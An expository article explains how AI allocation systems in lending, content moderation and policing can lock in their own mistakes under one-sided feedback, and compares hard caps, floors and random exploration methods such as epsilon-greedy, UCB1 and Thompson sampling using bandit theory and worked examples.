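# Hard caps and random exploration as safeguards against self-reinforcing allocation by AI systems

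## How an allocation system can confirm its own mistakes

Banks, online platforms and public agencies use AI systems to divide limited resources: credit among applicants, human reviewers among queues of flagged posts, patrols among districts, tasks among software agents. Such a system estimates how well each use of a resource will work, sends more to the uses with higher estimates, then revises its estimates from the results. But those results come mostly from where the system has already sent the resource.

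A lender learns whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it approves the application. Suppose the lender's model underrates some group of applicants because the early records happened to contain a few unlucky defaults. The lender then refuses most of the group, so it gets few new records that could correct the estimate. Allocation is self-reinforcing when its results feed into the next estimate in a way that makes a wrong estimate persist or get worse.

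The missing part of the record can be much larger than the visible part. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) assembled 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender, and found known repayment outcomes for 53,367 of them, about 14%. Collecting more records of the same kind does not close such a gap. The paper gives an invented example in which outcomes are visible for a quarter of a population whose members all look alike on paper, and half of the visible outcomes are good. Those records are consistent with any share of good outcomes in the whole population from 12.5%, if every hidden outcome is bad, to 87.5%, if every hidden outcome is good.

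Computer scientists call this condition one-sided feedback, meaning that outcomes are visible only for the options that received the resource. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) traces the idea to earlier work on "apple tasting" and lists spam filtering, credit card fraud and predicting reoffending among the other settings where it arises.

### Options, shares and regret

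An option is anything the system can give the resource to, such as an applicant group, a queue, a district or an agent. An option's share is the fraction of the resource, or of the decisions, that it receives. The standard mathematical model of choosing among options with unknown pay-offs is the bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that look identical but pay differently. The technical literature therefore calls options "arms".

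*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic version of the bandit problem, in which an algorithm chooses among K options over T rounds. In each round it picks one option and receives a reward drawn at random from that option's fixed, unknown distribution. It does not see what reward the other options would have given. By contrast, an investor who buys one stock can see from the day's prices how every other stock would have done.

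The simplest way to play is the greedy rule: always choose the option with the best estimate so far. To judge this or any other rule, theorists use regret, the total pay-off lost against a stated benchmark, which is usually the policy of choosing the best option every time. If μ* is the average pay-off of the best option and μ(a_t) is the average pay-off of the option chosen in round t, then regret after T rounds is

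R(T) = μ*·T − [μ(a_1) + μ(a_2) + … + μ(a_T)].

The growth rate of regret matters most. The best bandit algorithms hold regret to roughly the logarithm of T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If regret grows in proportion to T, the algorithm keeps losing at the same average rate however long it runs.

### A worked case of lock-in

Suppose option A succeeds 60% of the time and option B succeeds 50% of the time, but the system does not know these rates. It tries each option once and then follows the greedy rule. The probability that A fails its trial and B succeeds is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20.

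In that case A's average is 0 and B's is 1, so the rule picks B. B's average then falls towards 0.5 as failures come in, but it can never reach 0, because the first success stays in the record. Even if B failed in each of the next n rounds, its average would still be 1/(n + 1). A's average stays at 0, because only a new trial of A could change it. The greedy rule therefore never tries A again and loses an average of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 successes per round. After 1,000 such rounds, the expected loss is 100 successes. In this state, called lock-in, a wrongly neglected option receives nothing more, so the system can no longer correct the error. The 20% figure is a minimum, because other openings, such as a first success for both options, can also end with A abandoned.

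The system's estimate for B settles at about 0.5, which is correct, so an auditor who compared predictions with outcomes on the cases the system handled would find them in good agreement. The only bad estimate is the zero for A, and the system never collects another observation that could correct it. The lecture notes *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) point out that if every round revealed the outcome of every option, the greedy rule would amount to the ordinary statistical practice of choosing whatever fits the data best. It fails here because its choices also determine which data the system collects.

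Running more than one initial trial of each option makes permanent failure less likely, but it helps least when the options are close together. With ten trials of each, the chance that A fails every time is 0.4 to the tenth power, or about one in 10,000. But the system will still abandon A for good if A finishes the initial trials looking worse than B and B's average then stays above A's, which no longer changes. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves that with N initial trials of each option, the chance of permanent failure is at least of the order of 1/√N, as long as the true gap between the options is small compared with 1/√N. In that range, a hundred times as much initial data lowers this minimum risk only tenfold. When the gap is 0.1, as above, the range extends to roughly a hundred trials, and beyond it the bound falls exponentially.

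Users who will face the same choice several times have a reason to experiment, but this may not prevent permanent failure. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) models such users mathematically by giving each decision-maker a short run of consecutive rounds. Each inherits the full history and may explore for its own later benefit. In every instance of the model, whatever the fixed length of the run, permanent failure still has a positive probability and expected regret still grows in proportion to time.

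### Three sources of the loop

The only flaw in the worked case is that outcomes are missing. Real allocation systems can reinforce their errors in two other ways as well, and a remedy for one problem may not help with another.

Missing outcomes do the most damage when the visible cases provide no information about the hidden ones. Jiang and colleagues construct a population in which a tenth of the cases share no features with the rest and have a true value just above the cut-off for approval. With a probability that does not shrink over time, noise in the initial sample puts the estimate for this group just below the cut-off. A greedy learner then refuses the whole group in every later round, and no amount of further data about the other cases changes the estimate.

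Retraining can even drive a model away from the right answer. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which every loan applicant would repay. A feature has the value −1 for nine in ten applicants and +1 for the rest. The model multiplies this feature by a number between zero and some upper limit, and approves anyone whose score is zero or higher. Any positive multiplier therefore rejects nine-tenths of the applicants. Retraining on all cases would set the multiplier to zero, and the lender would approve everybody. But because everyone who gets a loan repays it, retraining only on approved cases pushes the multiplier to its upper limit, which is as far from the correct setting as the range allows.

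A system can also confirm its own mistakes by confusing counts with rates. It receives data from every option, but the amount depends on how much attention each option got. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, observe that if police spend 90% of their time in one of two districts, they will discover nine times as many incidents there as in the other, even when crime is equally common in both. Suppose each patrol has a 10% chance of discovering an incident in either district. Ninety patrols in district A then yield about nine incidents, and ten patrols in district B yield about one. A system that uses these totals as its measure of crime will keep sending 90% of patrols to A. Dividing by the number of patrols gives 10% in both districts. This error is much easier to repair than a missing outcome because the system's own logs already contain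 the information needed to correct it, at least while B still gets some visits.

Finally, the allocation may change what the system is trying to measure. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a lender that judges an applicant to be high-risk and grants the loan at a higher interest rate. The higher rate makes default more likely, and a default then enters the training data as if it confirmed the original judgement. The paper also describes speech recognition products that work badly for non-native speakers, who stop using them, so later training data come even more heavily from native speakers. Lending decisions can also change credit scores. In the model in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), a person's score rises after repayment, falls after default and stays the same after refusal, so approval can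 harm someone who is unlikely to repay.

A mistake is hardest to detect when the allocation itself changes the outcome being estimated, because the estimate may be accurate by the time anyone checks it. If a lender charges a group a punishing rate, even complete data on that group will show only how often people default at that rate. To find out how often they would have defaulted at the ordinary rate, the lender would have to charge that rate and collect new data.

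Pagan and colleagues find that feedback loops can perpetuate, reinforce or reduce existing biases, depending on which part of the system the decision feeds back into. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) compares three systems in simulations set in Baltimore. Bias grew in most scenarios for all three, but it grew unevenly and sometimes subsided before growing again. An operator who looked only at a period when bias had subsided could easily conclude that the problem had gone away.

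### When concentration is justified

A lopsided allocation can be correct. If A succeeds more often than B, a system that gives A nearly everything is working as intended, and one that splits the resource evenly loses 0.05 successes per round in the example above. The shares alone don't show whether an allocation is correct, because a system that gives 95% to the better option after testing both has the same shares as one that gives 95% to the worse option after an unlucky start.

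They differ in whether the system's data could still show it to be wrong. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) give an exact condition for this in problems where the system knows something in advance about how the options' pay-offs are related. They call an inferior option self-identifiable if its true average pay-off, combined with that prior knowledge, is enough to prove that it is inferior. Suppose the system in the example knew beforehand that the two success rates add up to 110% (an invented figure). After enough rounds with B, it would learn that B succeeds 50% of the time. It could then work out, without trying A, that A must succeed 60% of the time, and so correct its mistake.

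Without that knowledge, B's record fits a second possible world equally well, one in which B succeeds 50% of the time and A only 40%. Slivkins and colleagues call such an alternative a decoy. No number of rounds with B can distinguish the decoy from the truth. Their theorem covers problems with finitely many possible pay-off patterns. If every inferior option is self-identifiable, the greedy rule's expected regret grows only logarithmically. If a decoy exists and the system begins with one trial of each option, the greedy rule has some positive probability of staying with the decoy's favoured option for ever. That probability may be very small, but over a long enough run the expected loss from it exceeds any fixed loss from checking.

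Concentration is therefore unjustified when the data it produces could no longer show that a neglected option is better. A system can fail this standard even when it happens to have picked the right option. If A had succeeded and B had failed in the opening trials, the greedy rule would have locked in on A and done very well, but with no more evidence than it had in the unlucky case.

In some settings, the greedy rule gets the missing evidence without deliberate exploration. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) studies decisions in which each option comes with a description, such as an applicant's file, and the expected pay-off is a linear function of that description. It shows that small random variation in the descriptions is enough for the greedy rule to learn, because the cases it selects then differ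 enough to reveal the function. The rule needs no initial data if one function covers all options, but if each option has its own, as when a lender scores each applicant group separately, it needs enough early observations of each. Without them, regret can again grow in proportion to time.

Having many options can also help. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms*, Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020) prove that, for success-or-failure pay-offs, a greedy rule run on a random subsample of the options achieves the best possible growth rate of regret once the number of options exceeds the square root of the number of rounds (more than 100 options for 10,000 rounds). But this result concerns the total pay-off, and the rule never tries the options outside its subsample. That is harmless if the options are interchangeable advertisements, but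 much less so if they are groups of people seeking credit.

### Two safeguards

An operator who cannot count on such luck has to intervene in the allocation. A hard cap limits the share or amount an option can receive, whatever the system's estimates. Random exploration gives low-rated options a nonzero chance of being selected, so that the system can learn about them.

In the worked example, a cap would keep B from taking every round, while exploration would deliberately send some rounds to A. Both measures take resources away from the option that currently looks best, which is simply a loss when the estimates are right. Kannan and colleagues note that when the options are people, exploration can also sacrifice one person's interests for the possible benefit of others later. The question is whether limiting the favoured option is enough to get the neglected one tried again, or whether the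 system has to sample it on purpose, and what drawbacks each approach has in lending, content moderation and assigning tasks among AI agents.

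## What a hard cap does and does not guarantee

In the worked example, the greedy rule gave option B every round, and option A's record stayed at a single failure. If the operator had limited B to 75% of rounds, the remaining quarter would have had to go to A. A's average would have risen towards 60%, correcting the system's low estimate of it. If there had been a third option, the system could have given that option the remaining quarter and A nothing.

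### Kinds of cap

The word "cap" covers several kinds of limit. A cap on share limits each option to a fraction u of the decisions, which would have helped A. A cap on the size of one allocation is much weaker. A hypothetical lender that lends no one more than $10,000 can still give all its money to one applicant group if it can make any number of loans to that group. A limit on what an AI agent may spend on a single task has the same weakness.

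A total budget is a different kind of cap. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) models a learner whose choices use up resources as well as earning pay-offs. Each resource has a fixed budget, and the process stops as soon as total consumption of any one exceeds its budget. Time counts as a resource, so the ordinary bandit problem is the special case in which only time can run out.

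One of their examples is an advertiser with several ads that share one budget. A platform shows each new user one ad, and the advertiser pays if the user clicks. The budget limits total spending, but no rule divides it among the ads, so one ad can use all of it. In another example, each option draws on its own resource. There are d options, each choice earns 1, and option i uses one of the B units of resource i. A policy that sticks to one option earns B before its resource runs out, while a policy that rotates among all the options earns d times as much. Separate budgets therefore cap the total use of each option, but not its share of each round.

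A cap on B's total rounds can delay learning about A longer than a cap on B's probability in each round. Suppose the operator allows B at most 750 of 1,000 rounds. The greedy rule can use up all 750 before it returns to A, which leaves only 250 rounds to benefit from what it then learns. Limiting B's probability to 75% in every round would give A about 25 of the first 100 rounds.

Budget models usually let the learner do nothing. *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints* (2025), for example, includes an action that uses none of the budget and earns no reward. When doing nothing is allowed, a cap on the favourite option guarantees nothing to the others, because the system can leave the spare resource unused. A lender that reaches its cap for one group can make fewer loans instead of lending more to other groups.

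### Learning within limits

Celis, Kapoor and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Framework to Control Bias in Bandit-based Personalization*, built share caps into a bandit algorithm for choosing online content. They sort the content into groups and give each group i a lower bound ℓ_i and an upper bound u_i. In every round, and for every type of user, the selection probabilities must satisfy

ℓ_i ≤ total probability of the options in group i ≤ u_i.

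The main example is a news feed that limits Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning articles to 75% each. A Republican reader then gets at least 25% Democratic-leaning articles on average. The feed can still adapt to its readers by showing Republicans a 75/25 mix and Democrats the reverse, and it can choose freely among the articles within each group.

That freedom can hinder learning, because the guarantee covers only the group as a whole. The algorithm could fill the whole 25% with one article and never try the others. The limits also apply to probabilities, not counts. A reader with a 25% chance of seeing the other side's articles in each round still has a 5.6% chance (0.75 to the tenth power) of seeing none in ten rounds.

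The faster of their two algorithms, Constrained-ε-Greedy, needs two things from the operator besides the limits. One is a safe distribution, meaning a set of selection probabilities that would still obey every limit if each probability moved by some margin η. The other is a positive number L that sets how much the algorithm explores. Each round t then runs as follows:

1. The algorithm sets the exploration rate ε_t to 4/(ηL²t), or to 1 if that is smaller.
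2. It finds the permitted distribution with the highest estimated pay-off. If the groups do not overlap, this is easy: it gives every group its minimum, then adds as much as the limits allow to the best-looking option, then to the next best, until the probabilities sum to 1.
3. It draws an option from this distribution with probability 1 − ε_t, and from the safe distribution with probability ε_t.
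4. It observes the pay-off and updates the average for the chosen option.

A mixture of two permitted distributions is itself permitted, so the exploration never breaks the limits.

Measuring regret against the usual benchmark, which always chooses the best option, would make little sense here. If the best option's cap is very low, any algorithm that obeys it will lose heavily in every round, however much it has learned. Celis and colleagues therefore compare the algorithm with the best permitted policy, which someone who knew all the true pay-offs would choose within the same limits. Against that benchmark, expected regret grows at most in proportion to

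log T / (ηγ²).

Here γ is the difference in expected pay-off between the best and second-best "corners" of the permitted set, where a corner is a distribution that goes as far as the limits allow. The proof requires L ≤ γ.

With A at 60%, B at 50% and a 75% cap on each, one corner gives A 75% and earns 0.575 successes per round. The other gives B 75% and earns 0.525, so γ is 0.05. If the safe distribution is an even split, η is 0.25 and the schedule in the theorem sets the exploration rate to 6,400/t, so the algorithm would choose at random for its first 6,400 rounds. In their simulations, Celis and colleagues used 10/t, which makes only the first ten rounds fully random, so the proof covers an algorithm that explores far more than the one they tested.

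A logarithmic bound of this kind also doesn't measure how much the cap reduces performance, because the cap reduces the benchmark's performance too. The proof doesn't show that caps alone are enough for learning, since it relies on the random draws in step 3 to provide enough observations of every option.

### What is left for a neglected option

The guarantee from the cap alone follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose K options divide the whole resource and none may receive more than u. The other K − 1 options can take at most (K − 1)u between them, so each option's minimum share is

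1 − (K − 1)u, or zero if this is negative.

Celis and colleagues use the same expression for the lower bound that a set of caps implies. With two options and a 75% cap, it gives 25%. With three options and a 50% cap, it gives zero, because two options can take half each and leave the third with nothing.

With K options, a hard cap guarantees each one a share only if the cap is below 1/(K − 1). The cap must also be at least 1/K, or the system could not hand out the whole resource. The range between these limits narrows quickly as K grows.

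| Number of options | Lowest workable cap | Cap must be below this to guarantee every option something |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 50% |
| 5 | 20% | 25% |
| 10 | 10% | 11.1% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.01% |

With ten options, a cap guarantees the lowest-ranked one a share only if it forces a split very close to even. A looser cap of u still forces the system to use at least 1/u options, rounded up, so a 50% cap requires at least two and a 20% cap at least five. This breaks up a monopoly and makes the system test its runners-up, which may be enough for the operator if the best option is ranked second.

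Under a hard cap, the system still allocates the remaining share using estimates that may be wrong. Suppose a third option joins A and B, fails its only trial and so has an average of zero. Under a 50% cap, the greedy rule splits the rounds between A and B once each has had a success, since neither average can return to zero. The third option is stuck at zero, as A was before, even if its true success rate is 90%.

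### The permanent cost

A cap keeps costing something after the system has learned which option is best. If u is at least one half, the best option receives u and the runner-up can take all the rest. The loss per round is therefore

(1 − u) × (best pay-off − runner-up's pay-off).

For A and B under a 75% cap, the loss is 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 successes per round, or 25 over 1,000 rounds. With a cap below one half, some of the resource goes to options ranked third or lower, and the loss is usually larger.

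In the long run, the cap loses 0.025 per round, slightly less than the average of about 0.029 lost to lock-in from two possible openings. This comparison leaves out what the capped system loses while it is still learning. The first is the unlucky opening in the original example, which has a 20% chance of losing 0.1 per round, an average loss of 0.02. In the second, which also has a 20% chance, both options fail their first trials. If the system then chooses at random until one of them succeeds, B succeeds first in five cases out of eleven and the system abandons A, which adds about 0.009 to the average loss. A 90% cap would lose only 0.01 per round in the long run, but it would guarantee A only ten trials in every hundred rounds.

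With two options and a cap of u, the neglected option is guaranteed a share of 1 − u, and the cap keeps that same share from the best option. With more options, the two shares differ. For example, if one of ten options has a success rate of 60% and the other nine have 50% (invented figures), an 11% cap guarantees each option 1% of the resource but keeps 89% from the best one. The loss is 0.089 per round, almost the same as the 0.09 from ignoring the estimates and dividing the resource equally.

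The simulations by Celis and colleagues fit the two-option formula closely. In one set, users chose between two groups of four options. The success rates were 28%, 46%, 64% and 82% in the group that the user preferred and ten percentage points lower in the other, so the gap between the best options in each group was 0.1. The researchers gave both groups a minimum share ℓ, which with two groups is the same as a cap of 1 − ℓ, and raised ℓ from zero to one half. The constrained algorithms earned about ℓ/10 less per round than the unconstrained one, as the formula predicts. Under the "80% rule" that courts often use in discrimination cases, each group's share would have to be at least 80% of the other's, which means at least 44.4% of the total. Meeting this rule cost less than 5% of revenue. The cost was low because the gap was small, and doubling the gap would have doubled the cost.

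Their other simulations used reading records from 21 people, with 81 options in seven news categories. They limited the "risk difference", the most by which a category's share could differ between users. For x under one half, keeping it below 1 − x cost roughly 20x% of revenue, so a limit of 0.6 cost about 8%. When the limits were loose, the algorithms earned more if the researchers set them through caps than through minimum shares, because the caps guaranteed less. By the minimum-share formula, with seven categories, a cap guarantees a particular category some share only if the cap is below one sixth. Under loose caps, the algorithm could therefore keep most unpopular categories out of a user's feed.

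These revenue figures also depend on an assumption about missing data. The researchers set the pay-off to zero for categories that a user had never read, which they describe as pessimistic. But a recommendation system had chosen the articles in the original records for each user, and some people may have read nothing in a category because the system seldom offered it. Scoring those categories at zero treats a possible case of one-sided feedback as a known lack of interest, so the simulations cannot show what a cap would gain by correcting such a mistake.

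*Balanced News Using Constrained Bandit-based Personalization* (Kapoor, Keswani and colleagues, 2018) also presents a working prototype. It shows an ordinary personalised news feed beside one that, by default, keeps the share of liberal articles between 20% and 80%. If a new user clicks five liberal articles in a row, the ordinary feed can go on to show only liberal articles, while the constrained feed shows at most 80%. Users can move the limits with sliders. The designers call the choice of limits an important open problem, since asking users may not always be feasible or desirable.

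### Floors

An operator who wants to keep observing every option can require this directly with a floor on each option's share. If each of K options must receive at least ℓ, none can receive more than 1 − (K − 1)ℓ, so a floor implies a cap, just as a tight enough cap implies a floor. The two rules are equivalent when there are two options, but with ten options, a 1% floor lets the best one receive 91%. In the invented example above, the permanent loss would be 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.009 per round, about a tenth of the loss under the 11% cap, which guarantees the same minimum.

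*Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (Patil, Ghalme and colleagues, 2020) turns floors into a rule that works with any bandit algorithm. After every round t, each option i must have received at least r_i × t trials, rounded down, where r_i is its required fraction. If an option has fallen too far behind this quota, the rule chooses it, and otherwise the underlying algorithm chooses. An operator can also let options fall short by a fixed number of trials. Because the rule counts actual trials, it avoids the unlucky streaks that can occur under limits on probabilities.

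The floors also supply much of the data the system needs to learn which options are better. Patil and colleagues combine their rule with UCB1, a standard algorithm that favours options whose estimates are still uncertain. They show that, over a long enough run, regret against the best policy that respects the floors stays below a constant. UCB1 needs a number of trials of each inferior option that grows only with the logarithm of time, while the floor supplies a number that grows in proportion to time, so the floor eventually provides more data than UCB1 needs. This can take a long time. With a 10% floor and a gap of 0.1, their formula puts the crossover at roughly 91,000 rounds, though such bounds tend to be conservative. Regret against the ordinary benchmark still grows in proportion to time, because the system keeps giving trials to options already found to be worse.

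When the options are people, floors can matter for reasons other than learning. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (Claure, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to give each person a minimum selection rate v. The strict version divides time into blocks and reserves a slot for each person in every block. With two people and a 25% floor, it can reserve the first of every four turns for one person and the third for the other, leaving the remaining two to the algorithm. The random version, a form of random exploration, picks one of the K people uniformly at random with probability Kv in each round and otherwise follows the algorithm, so everyone's chance of being picked is at least v.

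Claure and colleagues tested the strict version with floors of 25%, 33% and 50% on 282 people, who played a cooperative form of Tetris in pairs while the algorithm decided who would place the next seven blocks. Weaker players trusted the system significantly more at 33% than at 25%. The researchers saw no drop in team scores as the floor rose, but the games lasted only 30 turns, too short to show much about whether a floor lowers scores in the long run. The study also had no group without a floor, because in pilot games the unconstrained algorithm had divided the blocks much as the one with a 25% floor did.

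A floor in the wrong place can even slow learning. In *Fair Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, Russo and Vannella (2024) study a system that tries to find the best option in as few trials as possible. Suppose there are ten options and nine of them trail the best by the same amount. In their model, the most efficient test gives the best option 25% of trials and each of the others about 8.3%, so a 1% floor for every option doesn't increase the number of trials needed. But suppose the operator, who doesn't know which option is best, happens to set a 10% floor for each of the nine inferior options and none for the best. The minimum number of trials then rises by a quarter. With 11% floors, it is almost seven times as high, because only 1% of trials remain for the best option and the system learns very slowly how good that option is.

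### Using both bounds

Floors and caps can also work together. *Planning to Fairly Allocate* (Herlihy, Prins and colleagues, 2021) considers a clinic that can help only k of its N patients at a time. Each patient's condition changes whether or not the clinic intervenes. The standard method ranks patients by how much an intervention would help, and it tends to give all the help to a few. The paper's alternative, ProbFair, keeps each patient's chance of selection between a floor ℓ and a cap u and still selects exactly k patients each time.

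Most of the protection comes from the lower bound on each patient's chance of selection. When a system selects k of N patients at once and caps each patient's chance at u, the cap alone guarantees each patient a minimum chance of k − (N − 1)u. With 100 patients and 20 places, as in the paper's main simulation, the cap would have to be between 20% and 20.2% to guarantee anyone a chance above zero.

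That simulation ran for 180 rounds. With a minimum chance of 5.6% per round, or about ten expected interventions per patient, ProbFair kept 88.7% of the standard method's benefit. With a 10% minimum, it kept 80.8%. Giving everyone turns in a fixed order kept only 57%. But ProbFair assumes that the clinic already knows how each patient responds to treatment, and it does not learn. These figures therefore measure the benefit lost by spreading help more widely, without any gain from correcting wrong estimates. In a system with doubtful estimates, the same minimum might sacrifice less benefit, or none.

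### Caps that may be exceeded for a penalty

Fixed bounds are hard to choose. In *Disincentivizing Polarization in Social Networks*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2023) ask how a regulator would compare the right limits for fashion and for major world events, and why a platform should have to show people something nobody wants. They propose a relative rule, under which each user's chance of seeing a category must be at least γ times the average across all users. They call γ a hard cap on personalisation, though for each category it works as a floor that moves with the average.

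They chose this form because a more obvious one treats minorities badly. Suppose 80% of users like only one kind of content and 20% like only another (invented figures). If the platform must keep each user's mixture within 20 percentage points of the average, the policy with the highest reward shows the majority only its favourite content and shows the minority its own favourite just 25% of the time. Under the relative rule with γ at one half, the majority sees the other content 10% of the time and the minority sees its own favourite 60% of the time.

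However, the relative rule gives little protection against lock-in. If the platform no longer shows a category to anyone, the average is zero, and so is γ times the average. Borgs and colleagues consider it an advantage that the platform need not show content that interests no one, but a platform that has abandoned a category after an unlucky start cannot tell whether anyone is interested in it.

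They also analyse a softer version, in which the platform may break the rule but incurs a penalty proportional to the size of the violation. Another variant bases the penalty on what users actually saw rather than on the platform's internal probabilities. This flexibility is useful when the estimates are good, since the platform can exceed the limit where the gain is large, but it can defeat the purpose of the cap when the estimates are bad.

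Suppose the operator of the two-option system subtracts 0.2 successes for each unit of share that B receives above 75%. A's average is stuck at zero and B's has settled at 0.5. Moving the last quarter of the rounds from A to B appears to gain 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 successes per round, and the penalty is only 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. The system therefore gives B every round, and its estimate of A is never corrected, even though A is the better option. The more the system underestimates A, the larger the penalty needed to prevent this. To work as a hard cap, the penalty per unit of share would have to exceed the largest possible gap between the two estimates, which is 1 when every trial either succeeds or fails.

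## What random exploration does and does not guarantee

A cap on option B leads the system to try option A again only if the other options can't absorb the rounds that B gives up. Random exploration doesn't depend on this, because it gives A some chance of being chosen no matter how low its estimate has fallen.

### Exploring at a constant rate

The simplest method is ε-greedy, where ε (epsilon) is the exploration rate. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, describe it as a well-known rule. Each round runs as follows:

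1. With probability 1 − ε, the system chooses the option with the highest average so far.
2. With probability ε, it picks one of the K options at random, each with the same chance.
3. It observes the pay-off and updates that option's average.

If a system picks uniformly at random among all K options with probability ε, each option has at least an ε/K chance of being chosen in every round. The random pick can also select the current favourite, so with two options and ε = 0.1, the neglected option gets 5% of rounds on average, not 10%.

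In the unlucky opening, A (which succeeds 60% of the time) failed its only trial and B (50%) succeeded, so the greedy rule never tried A again. With ε = 0.1, A gets a trial about once every 20 rounds. After n trials, the standard error of A's average, which measures its typical distance from the true rate, is √(0.6 × 0.4/n). The standard error falls to 0.05, half the gap between the two success rates, when n = 0.24/0.0025 = 96, which takes about 1,900 rounds. By then, the chance that A still looks worse than B is about 3%.

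The system will often switch to A much sooner. If B's average is 0.5, A overtakes it once A has more successes than failures, which takes ten more trials on average, or about 200 rounds. A then gets 95% of rounds while it stays ahead. The figure of 1,900 rounds is how long a fairly reliable comparison takes if A stays behind throughout.

Even after the system has learned that A is better, the random picks still send 5% of rounds to B, which loses an average of 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 successes per round for as long as the system runs.

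| Exploration rate | Neglected option's share | Rounds needed for 96 trials | Permanent loss per 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 9,600 | 1 success |
| 10% | 5% | 1,920 | 5 successes |
| 20% | 10% | 960 | 10 successes |
| 50% | 25% | 384 | 25 successes |

Halving the exploration rate halves the permanent loss but doubles the wait. With two options, the loss is the same as under a cap that guarantees the same minimum share, so the last row matches the 75% cap. With ten options, a 10% exploration rate guarantees each option 1% of rounds, just as a 1% floor would. A cap could guarantee that minimum only by forcing a near-even split. But at 1% of rounds, a neglected option would need about 9,600 rounds to get its 96 trials.

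### Letting the rate fall

Because the permanent loss never stops, regret under a constant rate grows in proportion to time. Auer and colleagues avoid this by reducing the rate as the estimates improve. In round t they set it to

ε_t = cK / (d²t), or to 1 if that is smaller.

Here d is a number no larger than the gap between the best option and the runner-up, and c is a constant that the operator chooses, with a suggested value slightly above 5. The chance of choosing an inferior option then falls roughly as 1/t, so regret grows only logarithmically with time.

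With two options, a gap of 0.1 and c at about 5, the exploration rate is 1,000/t. The system chooses at random for its first 1,000 rounds, explores in 10% of rounds by round 10,000 and in 0.1% by round one million. Over a million rounds, the random picks give B about 3,950 trials and lose 395 successes, compared with 5,000 lost at a constant 10% rate. But over the first 10,000 rounds, the falling rate loses more successes than the constant rate (165 against 50), and its total loss is smaller only after about 49,000 rounds. A system that will make only a few thousand decisions may be better off with a small constant rate.

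The rate must not fall too fast either. If it fell as 1/t², the expected number of exploratory rounds would be less than two however long the system ran, and A could stay locked out permanently.

The operator must also know something about the gap to use the formula, before the system has learned which option is best. In their simulations, Auer and colleagues set d to the true gap and searched for a good value of c for each problem. With this tuning, the rule almost always beat the alternatives they tried. But no single value of c worked reasonably well on all seven problems, and performance dropped quickly when the tuning was poor. The rule also did less well on some problems with many inferior options, because its random picks test a clearly inferior option as often as a promising one.

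### Exploring where the record is thin

Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rules decide what to explore without any random draws. UCB1, the version that Patil and colleagues combined with floors, tries each option once and then always chooses the option with the highest value of

average so far + √(2 ln t / n_i),

where n_i is the number of trials option i has had and ln is the natural logarithm. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks each time the system tries the option and grows slowly while the system ignores it.

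After the unlucky opening, A has an average of 0 and B an average of 1. Both have had one trial, so their bonuses are equal and B is chosen in round 3. B's bonus then shrinks with each trial. Even if B succeeds every time, A's total overtakes B's by round 7 and A gets its second trial. ε-greedy cannot guarantee A another trial by any fixed round. With ε = 0.1, there is a 0.6% chance that A gets no trial in 100 rounds.

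UCB1 can be used without knowing the gap. Auer and colleagues prove that its expected number of trials of an inferior option is at most (8/Δ²) ln T plus a small constant, where Δ is that option's shortfall. For B, this is about 11,000 trials in a million rounds. They also cite a 1985 result by Lai and Robbins that gives the minimum number of trials for any rule that performs well across all such problems, which is about 680 for B. UCB1's proven limit is about 16 times that minimum, but the actual number of trials can be well below the limit.

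Thompson sampling uses random draws but concentrates them on the options that might still turn out to be best. For options that either succeed or fail, *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) describes the method as follows. The system begins by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each option. After S successes and F failures, its beliefs about an option follow a curve called the Beta(S + 1, F + 1) distribution, which narrows around the observed rate as the record grows. In each round:

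1. The system draws one possible success rate at random from each option's distribution.
2. It chooses the option with the highest draw.
3. It adds the result to that option's successes or failures.

After the unlucky opening, A's draw beats B's with probability one in six. If B's record then settles at 50% while A still has only its single failure, A's chance rises to one in four, far more than the 5% it gets under ε-greedy. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) simulates options with success rates of 90%, 80% and 70%. By round 1,000, Thompson sampling chooses the best option in the vast majority of runs, while the greedy rule sometimes settles on a worse one.

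Thompson sampling never reduces an option's chance of being chosen to zero, but it sets no fixed minimum. Suppose option A has failed ten times in a row, which happens about once in 10,000 starts, and option B's observed success rate has settled at 50%. A's draw then exceeds 0.5 with probability 1 in 2,048, so its next trial comes after about 2,000 rounds. Under ε-greedy with a 10% exploration rate, it would come after about 20. UCB1 would return to A after B had received about 50 trials. An operator who must promise every option a minimum amount of attention can calculate that minimum directly from a constant exploration rate, but not from Thompson sampling.

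### When conditions change

The logarithmic guarantees assume that each option's average pay-off stays the same. Under that assumption, a system that has tested B thoroughly has little reason to test it again. But if B improves, the system may not detect the change without new tests.

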